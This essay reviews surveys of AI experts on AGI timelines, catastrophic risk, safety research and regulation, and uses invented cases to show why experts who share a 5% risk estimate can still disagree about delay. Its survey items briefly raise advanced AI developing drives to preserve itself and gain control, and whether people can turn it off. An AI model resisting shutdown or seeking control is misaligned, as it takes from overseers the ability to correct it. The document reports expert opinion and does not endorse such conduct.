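In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI and how much they agreed with nine statements about it. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it behaves badly, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts who leaned towards the first cluster wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon rated their agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly"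 at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8.

These are clusters of opinions, and an expert can hold opinions from both. Field linked two opinions when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough for many people to hold a mixture of views. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

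The differences between professions are larger:

| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
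| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". But in the UCL survey, respondents who believed in AGI tended to want faster development. Confidence that people can control AI could explain the difference. Safety researchers overwhelmingly rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, so for them the arrival of AGI is bad news, while someone who expects AGI and trusts that people can turn it off has much less reason to wait.

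That explanation is based on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and their averages are consistent with a group of just seven. Most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge, and Field invited them because they worked on safety. People in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated but the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, so people can apparently value safety work even if they think those risks are overstated.

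Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Among experts familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight. The links between familiarity and opinion are also weak. Familiarity with another safety concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

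Field also tested whether reading the arguments would change experts' opinions. Each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random, including a summary by Stuart Russell of the danger that AI will do exactly what people ask and not what they want. Their opinions hardly changed. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of what someone would think after studying the subject, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded.

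### What researchers want done

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center reports a survey of 1,013 experts in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences. It is one of several surveys that asked about policy without going through a forecast:

| Question | Fieldwork | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
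|---|---|---|---|
| How much should society prioritize AI safety research? (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 70% more than now | 30% the same or less |
| What pace of progress would make you most optimistic for humanity? (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 35% slower | 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | About 40% no | 29% yes |
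| Will the US government regulate AI too little or too much? (McClain and colleagues) | August–October 2024 | 56% worry more about too little | The rest worry more about too much or are unsure |
| Which comes first, an acceptable balance of risk and benefit or the direct pursuit of AGI? (AAAI survey) | Published 2025 | 77% acceptable balance | 23% pursuit of AGI |
| Should AGI research halt until full safety mechanisms exist? (AAAI survey) | Published 2025 | At most 30% yes | 70% no |

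Many researchers who support precaution in general do not support delay. Grace and colleagues asked each question of a random subset of the same sample, so the results are comparable. If 70% wanted more safety research and 35% wanted slower progress, at least 35% wanted more research without slower progress.

Most of the 35% who wanted slower progress chose "somewhat slower" (30% of all respondents) rather than "much slower" (5%). Another 23% chose "somewhat faster" and 16% chose "much faster", so about 80% chose either the current speed or one step away from it. Most respondents didn't choose a slower pace even though Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which meant that slowing down wouldn't let a rival overtake them.

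However, the respondents answered in October 2023. Those who chose "current speed" were content with the pace of progress then and may feel differently about the pace in 2026, so neither supporters nor opponents of a slowdown can assume that these people agree with them now.

The results from the three AI Impacts surveys also allow a rough test over time:

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more safety research |
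|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points while the forecast date moved by one year, then by only two points while the date moved by 13 years. If shorter timelines were the main reason for wanting more safety research, the larger rise should have come in 2023. Different people answered each time, and only 167 answered this question in 2016, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point rise.

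Researchers can also think a problem is important without making it their first priority. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed respondents Russell's argument about AI that does exactly what people ask. Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

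Cost alone doesn't seem to explain which policies researchers support. More money for safety research costs society little, and a halt could cost a great deal. But according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82% of the AAAI respondents thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control. That would be very expensive for the companies. If everyone answered the questions about public control and a halt, at least 52% supported the first and opposed the second. These researchers seem to object more to stopping the work than to government power over the results.

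### Distrust of companies

McClain and colleagues found that 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 15% were more concerned than excited. Since 56% worried more about too little regulation than too much, at least 41% had this worry without being more concerned than excited about AI. 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally.

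Distrust of AI companies may be one reason. More than half of the experts (55%) had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 60% at universities and 39% in private companies. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. The two surveys reached different people, but researchers with similar forecasts could disagree about regulation if some trust the companies and others don't.

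In the Pew survey, 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Some of them must also have worried about too little regulation, since the two groups add up to more than 100%. Experts can therefore doubt that the government will regulate AI well and still want it to try.

Present harms are another reason to want rules. In the Pew survey, 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI and 55% about biased decisions. Experts can have these concerns without any view about when AI will match people. Because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so its figures describe only the people who replied. This limitation matters most where groups differ sharply. For example, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States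 over the next 20 years.

### Seeing high risk and high benefit

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% of AI scientists were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent, 4.4% positive and 25.3% sceptical.

An ambivalent scientist has strong reasons both to hurry and to wait, so knowing that they see a high risk doesn't reveal which policy they prefer. Their preference depends largely on how they weigh near-term benefits against long-run risk, which researchers in Germany have tried to measure.

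*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about the future of AI, such as AI "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public.

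Brauner and colleagues then estimated how strongly each person's ratings of risk and benefit went with their overall verdict:

| | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Benefit compared with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.195 | 0.623 | 3.2 times |
| Public | −0.361 | 0.703 | 1.9 times |

If the perceived risk of an application rises by 10 points, its perceived benefit must rise by about 3 points to keep an expert's overall judgment unchanged, but by about 5 points for a member of the public. An expert and a layperson could therefore agree on how risky and useful an application is and still disagree about whether it is worth having.

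The experts' figure is imprecise because the sample was small. If their true weight for risk were two standard errors larger than estimated, benefit would count for only about twice as much as risk, as it does for the public. The ratings also concerned personal risk from mostly everyday developments. Someone who worries little about a small risk to their privacy may worry much more about a small risk of extinction.

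The same study may help explain the UCL result. Among the German experts too, those who thought the developments more likely tended to find them more useful (a correlation of 0.40) and better overall (0.39). The correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

### How two people can agree on 5% and disagree about delay

Suppose a government is considering a one-year delay to advanced AI. On a simple calculation, the delay is worthwhile if

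*fall in the chance of catastrophe × size of the loss > benefits forgone.*

Let the benefits forgone equal 1, the value of one year of advanced AI. A catastrophe that destroyed the equivalent of 1,000 such years would then be a loss of 1,000. Five invented researchers might reason as follows:

| Researcher | Chance of catastrophe without delay | Chance with delay | Size of the loss | Expected loss avoided | Is the delay worth it? |
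|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 5% | 4.99% | 1,000 | 0.1 | No |
| C | 5% | 4% | 50 | 0.5 | No |
| D | 1% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Yes |
| E | 20% | 20% | 1,000 | 0 | No |

A, B and C would all put the risk at 5% on a survey. A thinks a one-year delay would give safety researchers time to fix something important, while B expects less careful developers to use the year to catch up. C agrees with A about the effect of the delay but counts mainly the people alive today, and so sees a smaller loss. D puts the risk much lower than B does but supports the delay because D thinks half of that risk is avoidable. E is the most pessimistic of the five but sees no point in waiting, because E expects that nothing anyone does in a year would help.

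Estimates of risk still matter when they are low, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Anyone who puts the total risk below 0.1%, as LeCun does, must then reject the delay. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% could support or reject it, depending on how much of that risk they think it would remove.

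Timelines affect both what a delay would achieve and what it would sacrifice, which may be why they predict policy preferences so poorly. If AGI is two years away, a one-year delay could allow 50% more time for safety work, but it would also postpone very large benefits that people could otherwise have had soon. If AGI is 40 years away, a one-year delay now sacrifices less, but it probably also achieves less, because nobody yet knows what kind of system needs to be made safe.

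The calculation also fits the popularity of safety research. If extra funding costs the equivalent of 0.05 and lowers the risk only as much as B expects a delay to, it avoids an expected loss of 0.1, which is more than it costs. B could therefore agree with both the 70% who supported more safety research and the majority who didn't want slower progress.

Few researchers are likely to have done this calculation before answering the survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that its probabilities have no sound basis. It is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding what either should do. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely catastrophe was and what pace they preferred, but not how much a slower pace would reduce the chance of catastrophe, which is the only point on which A and B differ.
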